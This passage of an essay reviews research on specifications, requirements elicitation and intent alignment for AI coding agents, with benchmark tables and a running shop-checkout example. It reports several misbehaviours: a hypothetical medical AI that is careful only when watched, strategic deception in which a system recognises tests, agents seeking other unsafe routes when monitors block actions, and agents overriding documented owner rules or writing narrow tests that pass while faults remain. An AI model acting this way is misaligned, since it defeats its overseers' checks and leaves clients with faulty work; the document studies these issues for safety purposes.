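The figures are more useful for seeing what kind of work replaces the specification. Roughly half of the later requirements could be inferred from the evidence already in the session. Inferring them is the analyst's job, and an implementer can do it without taking any decision away from the client. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether present models do this well. The other half did not follow from anything earlier in the session, so somebody had to choose. The user made the choices that were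 counted, because the annotators could count only requirements that a user eventually stated. If an agent settled a question by itself and the user never noticed, that question is missing from the count. These unnoticed choices matter most to the argument about intent alignment, and we can't tell from the count how many there were.

In the wider collection's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or pushed back in about half of all turns, for example by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work. Baumann and colleagues used language models to classify most of these messages and advise against taking the labels at face value. Still, the pattern suggests that without a specification, many users approve the work in small pieces after seeing it, instead of approving a plan beforehand.

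That works for faults the user can see. But people seldom think to write down security as a requirement, and its absence may go unnoticed for years. Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when agents write more than 99% of the code. In those sessions, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all the code. Missing instructions needn't be the cause, because people may use vibe coding for different sorts of software. But a user who doesn't read the code is unlikely to push back on a weakness in it, and the share of vibe-coded sessions rose from under 20% to over 50% within eight months.

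### Does better AI make specifications more important?

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue in *The Specification Paradox* that the more capable AI becomes at producing software, the more we depend on correct and complete specifications written by people. When programming was slow, a programmer had time to notice that a requirement made no sense and go back to the client. An AI can quickly build a single misreading of a requirement into the code, the tests and the documentation, so that all three are consistent but wrong.

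They call what happened at the checkout *specification overfitting*, which occurs when software closely matches the explicit specification but fails to solve the broader problem. They use *specification debt* for the incomplete and inconsistent descriptions that an organisation accumulates, each of which makes later software harder to generate and maintain.

Sirqueira and Faciroli's article is mainly a conceptual argument with evidence from other people's studies, and not all of that evidence supports the conclusion. In one study they cite, on compliance with regulations, GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it was given whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences. This shows that context helps, but context can come from payment logs, old code and error messages as well as from a specification written for the purpose. They also say that language models do not independently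 infer an organisation's implicit objectives. If that changes, written specifications will be needed less, and only for the choices that no record settles.

### Turning a request into something checkable

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that if users won't write specifications, the AI might be able to. Lahiri defines intent formalization as automatically translating an informal request into formal statements that a computer can check. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program might keep a single copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both programs do what the request says, and a formal statement would make clear which one the user gets.

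Lahiri distinguishes four kinds of formal specification, which become more complete and usually take more effort to produce. For the shop they might look like this:

| Kind | At the checkout | How one checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | If a payment goes through but the reply gets lost, the order ends up with one charge | Run the code on that case |
| Code contract | After any payment attempt, the order has at most one charge | The program checks this each time it runs |
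| Logical contract | For every possible sequence of replies and timeouts, the order has at most one charge | A verification tool tries to prove it in advance |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description of the payment process in a notation designed for the purpose | A tool generates the code from the description |

Any of the first three could have exposed the faulty retry module. The proof would also need a formal statement of how the payment company behaves, which is part of K, the domain knowledge. If that statement were wrong, customers could still pay twice even though the proof was valid, as in the handbrake example.

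Lahiri reports encouraging early results, mostly on small problems. The 3DGen system turned the published descriptions of 20 network formats into formal specifications, which a tool then used to generate programs that provably read the formats correctly. This result supports the commenter who wanted to specify narrow tasks, although engineers had already described these formats at length in ordinary prose. The shop owner's request gives a formalizer much less to start from.

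Another system, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs for a request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user a possible result for such an input and asks whether it is right. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but answering took the developers little effort, and they could reuse the approved examples as tests for later versions of the code.

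However, TiCoder finds an ambiguity only where its candidate programs differ. If every candidate for the shop resends the payment after a timeout, the owner never gets a question about lost replies.

### Who can say that the formal version is right?

A formal specification lets a computer check the program, but someone also has to check the specification. Lahiri acknowledges that only the user can say whether it is correct, because what the user meant exists only in the user's head. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, write that formalizing a request "only relocates the trust problem". They tried to find out how much of the specification can be checked without asking the user.

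The simplest method is to have a model write many specifications and take the most common one. This fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of the model's 30 specifications, eight shared an error that allowed the answer −1 even when such a position existed. Only five were correct, so the method selected an incorrect specification.

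Dai and colleagues instead have the model write the specification in two artificial languages, designed so that the model can't just copy the structure of one version into the other. They accept a specification only if a program proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming problems, this method did better than voting, whichever model they used. Even so, between 44% and 69% of the accepted specifications passed all their checks, depending on the model and the problems. The method accepted no specification for about 70% of the tasks in the easier set and 91% in the harder one. They used compact, fast models, and leading ones may well do better.

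Better models wouldn't remove every difficulty. Another task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but the request doesn't say what to do if the second word is empty. For that case, eight of ten specifications in one of the artificial languages gave the answer "no", while all ten in the other gave "yes". Dai and colleagues consider both readings plausible. Their method found a real gap in the request, but they conclude that only the person who wrote the request can settle which answer was wanted.

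Users may find it hard to tell whether a formal specification captures what they want. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had rated as strong. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. An empty result always meets those conditions, so a program that never found anything would have passed. Automatic checks exposed the flaw after the experts had missed it. A shop owner can't be expected to do better than the experts with a page of logic, which is a good reason to show users concrete examples, as TiCoder does.

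A further problem arises when the user is wrong about the world. Suppose the AI turns the owner's request into the test "after a timeout, the module sends the payment again". The owner would approve it, because it matches what they asked for. But if the AI asked how many times a customer should pay when the money has moved and the reply has gone missing, the owner would immediately say once. The owner has the authority to answer either question, but only their answer to the second protects customers. To ask it, the AI must first learn from the logs that replies go missing.

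## What changes when the implementer is trained and interprets ordinary language?

Suppose the owner has approved the right specification, one charge per order. An implementer still has to turn it into behaviour. The turnstile's programmer did that by writing code, which another engineer could compare line by line with the specification, S. The developers of a modern AI produce most of its behaviour by training it instead of writing code for it. They adjust a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs on many examples are good enough, and nobody chooses the individual rules that result.

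An AI like the shop's also takes its instructions in ordinary language and has to work out what they mean. Training and interpretation can each occur without the other. A camera system that spots road signs is trained but doesn't interpret anyone's wishes, while a freelance programmer interprets clients' wishes without having been trained the way an AI model is. Training makes it harder to check that work meets its specification, while interpretation affects who decides what the specification should have been.

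### Specifying a stop-sign detector

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry considers how to specify a task such as finding stop signs in photographs. A programmer couldn't build the system from the instruction "return only the images that contain a stop sign", because nobody can write rules that pick out every such image and no others. Berry instead proposes a specification that consists of measures of how often the system is right, acceptable values for those measures, and enough information about how people will use the system to decide trade-offs between them.

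Two common measures are recall, the share of the correct answers that the system finds, and precision, the share of its answers that are correct. Berry imagines 1,000 photographs, of which 200 show a stop sign. The system returns 400, and 190 of those really do show one. Then:

recall = 190 / 200 = 95%

precision = 190 / 400 = 47.5%

Whether this is good enough depends on the job. People collecting pictures to train another system can look through the 400 results and throw out the 210 mistakes, which takes much less time than looking through all 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to check, and if the car brakes for signs that aren't there, the driver behind may run into it. The same program could therefore meet the specification for one job and fail the one for the other. Berry suggests requiring the system to do at least as well as people, whose recall and precision on stop signs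 he guesses are about 99%. By that standard, his example system isn't fit even for collecting pictures, because people who check its results can remove mistakes but can't recover the ten signs it missed.

Berry fits this into Zave and Jackson's formula, S, K ⊢ R. The requirement, R, is that the system finds stop signs as well as a human would. The specification, S, contains the measures and their acceptable values. The domain knowledge, K, includes the assumption that the training pictures are representative of real roads. But whether a trained system meets S is now a question about the world, and the answer may not be a clear yes or no. Engineers have to use their judgement if, say, precision just misses its target while recall beats it.

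The turnstile's rule covered every push on the barrier, but nobody can tell from a recall of 95% which signs a car will miss. The 95% is also only an estimate. If the 200 signs were a random sample of those the system will meet, its true recall could easily be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 cases, a tester needs about 300 random cases without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the sample.

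Testers of ordinary software work from samples too, since nobody can try every input, but they can also read the code. An engineer who reads the retry module can see that it treats an order for one pound the same as an order for a thousand, so a test of one is good evidence about the other. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that people can have justified confidence in traditional software because they know exactly how it works. That overstates how well people understand many large programs. Still, training removes the understanding the paper describes, which lets engineers reason from tested cases to untested ones.

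### Examples in place of instructions

If training examples largely determine what a system does, choosing them partly specifies the system. Berry cites Kästner's view that preparing the training data is part of requirements engineering rather than implementation. For example, a team that wants its detector to recognise snow-covered signs adds pictures of them to the training data. Showing the customer how the trained system behaves is a form of validation.

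Training images are a poor way to convey the reasons behind a requirement. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the specification of training data as an open challenge. Engineers struggle to translate a requirement such as "detect pedestrians reliably" into a description of the data they need, and they often leave their assumptions about where the system will operate implicit in the data they select. A model may also learn a correlation that holds only in those data.

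This causes trouble in fields such as aircraft and medical devices, where developers must trace each test to the requirement it provides evidence for (*RBT4DNN*, 2025). When a component takes camera images as input, they can't easily state the requirement precisely enough to trace tests to it.

Teams that build products on language models increasingly skip writing a separate requirements document. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), they encode requirements as example questions with approved answers, scoring rules, and pass marks, and rerun these tests throughout the system's life. The client can still approve all of these, and so may keep authority over R. But approving 500 sample answers differs from approving a rule, because the client has to trust that the system will handle new questions as the client would have wanted.

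How much this matters depends on what the client receives. When an AI agent writes a retry module, the client receives ordinary code, which another person can read and test as before. Nobody needs to know how the agent works internally, just as nobody needs to know how the freelancer thinks. When the AI itself answers customers, issues refunds or drives the car, its behaviour is the product, and the client has to judge it mostly from samples. The comparison with engineering is therefore weaker for AI systems that act directly than for those that write software which people check before using it.

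### Whose mistake was it?

In ordinary projects, the programmer is at fault if a program doesn't meet the specification S, and the analyst is at fault if S is bad. In July 2026, Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* extended this distinction to AI. Its author helped develop a testing method that became standard for computer chips. Foretellix is a verification company, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that verification can find most misbehaviour.

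On this view, a *specification bug* occurs when the system does what people asked but they asked for the wrong thing. An *implementation bug* occurs when they stated the requirement clearly but training didn't cover enough variations of it, or later training weakened something the system had already learned. A medical AI that misses a rare disease because it never saw a case in training has an implementation bug. In a real example of a specification bug, a delivery robot standing still blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get off a crossing. Nobody had written that a robot doing nothing can be unsafe, because nobody had thought of it. In the author's experience, mistakes of this kind are what ruin projects and kill people.

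Another of the post's examples is harder to classify. A hypothetical medical AI works carefully when a doctor is watching and cuts corners when alone. The developers rewarded the right behaviour throughout training, but the cases with a doctor present were also the more severe ones, and the system learned "be careful when a doctor is present" instead of "be careful when the case is severe". Both rules fit nearly all the training cases, but they conflict when a patient is severely ill and no doctor is there.

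If the team had written "take extra care with severe cases", the system's taking less care when the doctor leaves would be an implementation bug, because it broke a clear rule. But if the training data are part of the specification, as Berry and Kästner suggest, it is a specification bug, because the data fitted either rule. The label affects who has to fix it. Foretellix describes a chain in which a laboratory trains a general model, a company turns it into a medical product, and a hospital adapts that product to its needs. The hospital is the client, but it may never have seen the training data that led to the behaviour. In an ordinary project, the client or its representative could at least have read S.

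The author proposes coverage-driven verification as a remedy. Testers list the ways situations can differ, such as severity and supervision, sample systematically across the combinations, and track which combinations they haven't tried. This would expose the careless medical AI as soon as someone tested severe cases with no doctor present. But it helps only with differences someone has listed, and the robot's designers hadn't listed standing still as a hazard. The method makes testing more thorough, but testers still need an analyst who understands the client's world.

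The author accepts that the comparison with bugs fails for strategic deception, where a system pursues a hidden aim, recognises tests, and behaves well during them. Samples of its behaviour are then no guide to the rest. An AI that satisfies Christiano's definition of intent alignment would not deceive its operator this way. But the operator's evidence that the AI satisfies the definition comes largely from watching what it does, and deception would make that evidence unreliable. The author thinks that fixing ordinary bugs makes deception easier to diagnose, because fewer innocent explanations remain for odd results. That is plausible, but so far it is only a research plan.

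### Guarding the parts nobody can inspect

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should concentrate on building trustworthy systems around AI models instead of trying to make the models themselves trustworthy, which they consider intractable. They treat the AI as an untrusted black box. Other components check its outputs while the system runs, separate it from anything it could damage, and bring the system to a safe state when something goes wrong. Their short position paper presents no experiment, but it draws on a long tradition of building dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail.

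The shop could do this by placing a guard, a small conventional program, between the checkout and the payment company. Before each payment request leaves the shop, the guard looks up the order and blocks the request if the order already has a charge or if an earlier request is still unresolved. The shop no longer needs to know how the AI wrote the retry module or why. Given accurate payment records, an engineer can deduce from the guard's specification that no order is charged twice. This satisfaction argument is as good as the one for the turnstile, but it depends on the guard instead of the AI.

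But the owner needs exactly one charge per order, and the guard ensures only that there is at most one. As *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) recounts, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce precisely the *safety properties*. These are requirements that a program can violate only at some definite moment, after which nothing it does can repair the violation. "At most one charge" is a safety property, because a second charge breaks it permanently. "Every order eventually gets a charge" isn't, because the charge might still come, however long the shop has waited. Monitors that can also suppress actions or insert new ones can enforce more. For instance, the guard could send a missing payment request itself, but it would then be doing part of the checkout's job, and somebody would have to specify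 that part too.

Evidence from AI agents suggests that the missing half is a practical problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour. In one study of household agents, run-time monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. In another, on agents that carry out transactions for customers, the monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they looked for other ways to reach the goal that were also unsafe. Both results come from single studies in narrow fields. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main findings in this literature the lowest of four grades of certainty, so better studies may well produce very different figures.

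Somebody must also be able to state what the guard should prevent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes two recent guards that take account of how far a task has progressed. One compares each proposed action with the current state of an airline's bookings. Both check rules that people wrote beforehand for a whole field of work, rather than rules derived from the user's current request. Language models can't yet derive such rules reliably. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

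Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this limit. Their approach works best for a system with a specific purpose, such as a car or a logistics program, because engineers can then list the possible harms and decide how reliable each part must be. At the other extreme are general-purpose agents that program, do research and answer letters, for which it is "not easy to specify correctness, nor to check for it". Before the shop could install its guard, somebody had to discover that replies go missing after the money has moved. The shop has no analyst, so the AI has to discover this itself.

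### The AI as analyst

A compiler translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, and it does this without any information about the programmer's goals. The shop's AI can't work that way, because "Add a retry module to pay again" doesn't specify when to retry, how often, or what to do about a payment that has already gone through. The AI must settle these points to write any code, so whatever it decides, it acts as both analyst and builder.

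Some engineers on the large projects of the 1980s did both jobs, and colleagues credited them with saving whole systems. But they worked among hundreds of people, who could review the plans and object. An AI agent can go from reading a sentence to delivering finished work in a single session, and it usually writes the tests as well.

Liu and colleagues describe the situation formally. A task has a set of true requirements, R = {r₁, …, rₙ}, each of which the finished work, *x*, either meets (1) or does not (0). The outcome is their product:

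U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

This equals 1 only if the work meets every requirement. The agent can improve its inferred requirements (its working estimate of R) by delivering work and hearing from the user when something goes wrong, or by reading the records and running experiments before delivery. Liu and colleagues call an agent *outcome aligned* if it delivers work with U = 1 while the user's stated requirements are still incomplete. Despite the name, outcome alignment depends mostly on what Christiano would count as knowledge and skill.

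### The TiGanEval experiment

To measure this ability, Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) with 40 tasks in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five true requirements, all of which a program can check. AI agents drafted the tasks from existing ones that had complete instructions. They removed most of the requirements from the instructions and left evidence for each in the project's code, its records, or the results of experiments the agent being tested could run. Human experts then reviewed and repaired every task. The shortened instructions include none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, and never more than two.

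The models worked under three conditions:

- **Literal.** The model receives the partial instruction and must treat it as the complete specification. It has to leave other unmet requirements alone, "even when fixing them would improve the project".
- **Partial.** The model receives the same instruction, but its standing orders call the owner's messages "evidence about the project, not a specification". It should investigate and decide for itself what the work must contain.
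- **Full.** The model has the same standing orders as in the partial condition, but the instruction contains all the requirements.

Another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, plays the owner. It receives only the owner's background and initial beliefs, the messages so far, and whatever the owner has just seen or heard. When a delivery fails, it receives a description of a consequence that a real owner might notice, such as a customer who has paid twice, but not the requirement the agent missed. It then writes the owner's next message. The agent may deliver up to four times in the literal and partial conditions but delivers only once in the full condition.

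Liu and colleagues tested twelve models. Eight count as frontier models. Three of these are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and five are from Chinese developers. The table gives the percentage of the 64 tasks in which each frontier model met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first delivery | Partial, first delivery | Partial, within four deliveries | Full, single delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
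| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

In the full condition, somebody has already done the analyst's work, as in the zoo example, and the larger models usually do the rest. Without that work, their completion rates on the first delivery fall by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol drops from 41 tasks to 7. The other four models are much smaller, and none of them completed more than 16% of the tasks even with full instructions, so their results mainly show that they can't handle such projects.

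Those losses look larger because missing one requirement out of five counts as failure. Liu and colleagues also report the average share of requirements met, which they call the Score. By this measure, the frontier models lose between 23 and 43 points, which is still a lot. But GPT-5.6-Sol met almost half of the requirements in the partial condition, though the instruction stated very few of them.

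All eight models met more requirements on their first delivery when told to investigate, treating the instruction as evidence, than when told to obey it literally. Their Score was 16 to 34 points higher. The gain in fully completed tasks was smaller, between about 2 and 19 points. So an AI that behaves like the textbook programmer, but has no analyst to write S for it, does worst here.

### How the models went wrong

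In one task, Marek, the owner, wants a program that checks every night whether his company's online services still have their approved settings. Each morning an employee will work through a list of new problems, and each Monday Marek will present a figure for how many services comply. His message states only one of the five requirements: the check should ignore the order of settings and shouldn't report a setting just because it is missing from the data. The agent has to work out the other four from the project's notes and recordings of earlier runs. They include how to count the services and what to do when a problem disappears and then comes back.

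GPT-5.6-Luna met all five requirements at once when given full instructions, but only one when given just Marek's message. The simulated Marek then complained first about duplicate entries, then about a total that didn't add up, and finally about leftover data. Luna had everything right on its fourth delivery, including one requirement that no message had mentioned, which it met because it adopted the project's own rules for records instead of just removing the duplicates. GPT-5.6-Sol met two requirements at first and never met more, and it changed nothing in its last two deliveries.

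Luna's four literal attempts at the same task met none of the requirements, not even the one Marek had stated. The project's files contained the complete rule for comparing settings, but the model, told to infer nothing, didn't apply all of it. An implementer who refuses to look beyond a client's words may therefore fail to carry out even those words, because people write instructions assuming the reader knows the context.

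Reporting a problem often wasn't enough to get it fixed. Among the frontier models, the next delivery fixed 45% of the problems the owner had reported, and the one after that fixed another 15%. For most of the remaining 40%, the same model met the requirement when someone had written it out in full, but the models often couldn't infer the requirement from a symptom. Requiring the agent to write a plan before editing anything didn't help. In tests with three models, the share of completed tasks stayed the same or fell, often because the agent stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

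Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts from the partial condition, drawn from all twelve models, and assigned each a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own | 25 |
| The agent's own test run displayed the violation, but the agent never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent repaired the reported instance but not the rule behind it | 11 |
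| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief against the records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent got stuck in a loop, ran out of room or otherwise broke down | 24 |

In the largest group, the agents kept defending their own rules from one delivery to the next. A human analyst might also prefer a tidy rule to the client's odd one, but would normally have to put it in a document for the client to approve. In the group of 11, the agents tested their own work and wrote tests only for the case the owner had complained about. The tests passed, but the rest of the problem remained, which a separate tester might have caught by testing the other cases.

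Repeating the whole experiment three times for two of the models changed the Scores by only a few points, and 96% of 150 regenerated messages from the simulated owner were faithful to what the owner had seen. Other uncertainties matter more. None of the models came from Anthropic, and Google's only entry was a small open model. Unlike many real owners, the simulated owner answers promptly and reveals new information only after a failure. Liu and colleagues also report no results for human programmers, so the experiment can't show whether the AI does the analyst's job worse than the person a small shop would otherwise hire. A freelancer who got Marek's message might miss several of the same requirements.

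### Who decides how to read the client?

The literal and partial conditions differ only in the model's standing instructions, which the owner didn't write. Someone else decided how much weight the model should give the owner's words, and that decision changed what the owner got. With commercial systems, the developer makes much of this decision through training and general instructions, before a particular client types anything.

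Human implementers respond to framing too, like the postgraduates who designed different apps depending on whether a list said "shall" or "might". An engineering firm may have a house policy on questioning clients' briefs, and nobody would accuse it of taking over the clients' decisions. But a client can choose another firm, or ask the engineer how they understood the brief. A client who uses an AI can sometimes exercise similar control by writing "do exactly this and nothing else". The shop owner had no reason to add such an instruction, so the developer's default applied.

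Liu and colleagues fixed the true requirements for every TiGanEval task before any model started work, so a good default would leave the client better off in each one. The agent that planned each task had to choose requirements necessary for "any reasonable owner of the project". Human reviewers then checked that the evidence pointed to a single required behaviour. This makes the scores meaningful, but it also means a defender of intent alignment can say that every lost point was due to a lack of skill and that better models will recover it.

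The same design excludes clients who have no requirement yet. In Marek's project, the recorded runs show that the program should open a new entry when a problem returns after being fixed. At a company with no earlier runs, the agent would have nothing to consult. It could open a new entry, so that nobody overlooks the problem's return, or reopen the old one, so that the history stays in one place. The owner may never have thought about it. In TiGanEval, agents that made up their own rule lost points because the project documented a different one. At this company, no documented rule would contradict the agent's invention, and the owner might work with it for years without learning that there was another option.

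## Can the AI fill the gaps by asking questions?

When the company's records contain no rule for a recurring problem, the agent can ask the owner. Engineers would do the same as part of elicitation, which means finding out what the client needs through questions, observation or prototypes. Coding agents such as Claude Code already have a tool for asking the user questions. If AI systems elicit well, the lack of a written specification matters much less, because the client makes the choices that the records leave open.

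### When is a question worth asking?

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking a question interrupts the client and holds up the work until a reply arrives, and that too many questions make the client trust the agent less. An agent that never asks avoids these problems but has to act on its guesses.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's current guess is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of interrupting the client. If the client knows the answer and the agent will make good use of it, a question is worth asking when

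p × L > c

Suppose the agent working on the shop's checkout thinks there is a 5% chance that a simple retry isn't what the owner needs. A wrong guess would cost £2,000 in refunds, bank fees and lost customers, while interrupting the owner would cost £10 in time and delay. The expected cost of guessing is 0.05 × £2,000 = £100, so the agent should ask. The agent also has to word the message that customers see while they wait. It thinks its draft has a 40% chance of being wrong, but changing the message later would cost only £5. The expected cost of guessing is £2, so the agent should pick a wording and carry on.

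Suppose the agent puts the chance that the retry is wrong at 0.1%. The expected cost drops to £2 and the agent doesn't ask, although the double charges are just as likely as before. An overconfident agent can apply the rule correctly and still make an expensive mistake. There may also be a cheaper way to find out than asking. If reading the payment logs costs 20p, the agent should read them first, and may then have a better question or no need to ask.

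### Do agents notice what they don't know?

To test this, Pu and colleagues took tasks with complete instructions and had a language model mark pieces of each instruction that an agent might need, such as which file to use. They deleted one or two of these pieces and ran agents on the result to see whether the loss mattered. They kept 285 variants: 100 software repairs, 100 tasks using various online tools, and 85 pieces of office work at a simulated company. Another language model, which has the deleted text, plays the user. It answers questions about that text and otherwise tells the agent to use its own judgement.

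On the tasks with online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the shortened instructions, and on 78% when it could ask questions. It had solved all of the original tasks because Pu and colleagues selected only tasks that it and two other models could solve. The other four models gained 21 to 32 percentage points from asking. On office work, asking added only 4 to 7 points.

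The models differed greatly in how often they asked. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its share of tasks solved rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. But on the tasks with online tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts and gained less than half as much per question as the other models.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), penalises an agent both for asking needless questions and for missing necessary ones. Human annotators put 1,131 gaps into 300 tasks, of which half are software repairs and half are database queries. Some gaps are missing facts, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be, while others are ambiguities or contradictions. The "human" who answers the agent's questions is again a language model, which compares each question with a list of the gaps and returns either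 the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question".

The score uses the two measures that Berry applied to stop signs. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. The two combine as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions and only four are relevant, but those four resolve four out of five gaps, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is about 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

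The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the percentage of gaps it resolved when it had to decide for itself what to ask.

| Model | Databases, full information | Databases, must ask | Gaps resolved | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
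| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

An agent passes a task only if it resolves every gap, and there are usually three to five, so the success rates exaggerate how bad the models are at asking. The recall figures are a fairer measure, but they are still low. According to Trinh and colleagues, the GPT models usually start building without noticing that anything is missing. In the inequality, this means the models' estimate of *p* is too low.

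### Gaps that don't stop the work

Agents are more likely to notice some gaps than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Constraints are rules about what the agent may do, such as which data it may open. Five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that run a model and give it tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the work and keeps to the constraints of the complete version.

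Nobody replied to the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked for information, they replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This assumes that a reply would have supplied everything the agent lacked.

| Version | Finished the work (%) | Kept to constraints (%) | Succeeded (%) | Estimated success with replies (%) |
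|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Replies would raise success by about 15 points on average when the goal is unclear, by 8 when the context is, and by only 3 when the constraints are. The last figure is low mainly because the agents seldom asked about constraints. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but one that doesn't know about a restriction can still finish the job. Agents with missing constraints did so slightly more often than agents with complete instructions. The zero for missing constraints is harsh, because it counts rules that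 nobody had told the agent, and a human contractor might have broken some of them too. But it illustrates a real weakness of elicitation, since people ask about a rule only if they suspect there is one.

The retry module has this problem because an agent can finish it without thinking of lost replies. A good analyst would think of them, having seen other payment systems go wrong.

### When to ask, and about what

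How much an answer helps also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, reason that an agent can't undo what it has already done on a wrong assumption. If C(t) is the share of its actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing information, then

value of the answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

To measure how the timing of an answer matters, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of the *LHAW* variants, stopped the agents from asking questions, and inserted a message containing the missing information at a fixed point in each run. On tasks with online tools and a missing goal, agents solved 78% if the message came a tenth of the way through. This fell to 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as the 40% they solved with no message. When the missing piece was an input, such as the file to use, the message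 lost its value more slowly. These results come from only 18 combinations of model and task for goals and 28 for inputs. On software repairs, agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through solved 71%, compared with 46% for those that never did. This contradicts Gulati and colleagues' claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer.

In a further 300 sessions of office work, the agents could question a simulated user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions seem late, although timing made no clear difference when goals were missing from office tasks. Agents solved only 20% of those tasks even with complete instructions from the start.

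Asking everything at the beginning doesn't solve the problem either. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read only the task description, without looking at the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. An agent seems to need to explore before it knows what to ask, and to ask before it builds much on a guess. Like an analyst, it could study the records before changing anything. But order alone isn't enough, since making agents plan first didn't help in TiGanEval.

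Some answers also help more than others. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from reports of real software faults. Across 700 shortened reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They measured how much each kind of information contributed using Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each contributor with its average effect across all combinations of the others. Details of the error, such as a crash message, had the highest value, at 0.18. Guidance on how to make the repair came next at 0.10, and a description of what the program should do instead had only 0.06. The margins of error overlap, so this order is only tentative. It also needn't conflict with *AM-Bench*, where unclear goals did so much damage, because the goal of a fault report is usually obvious.

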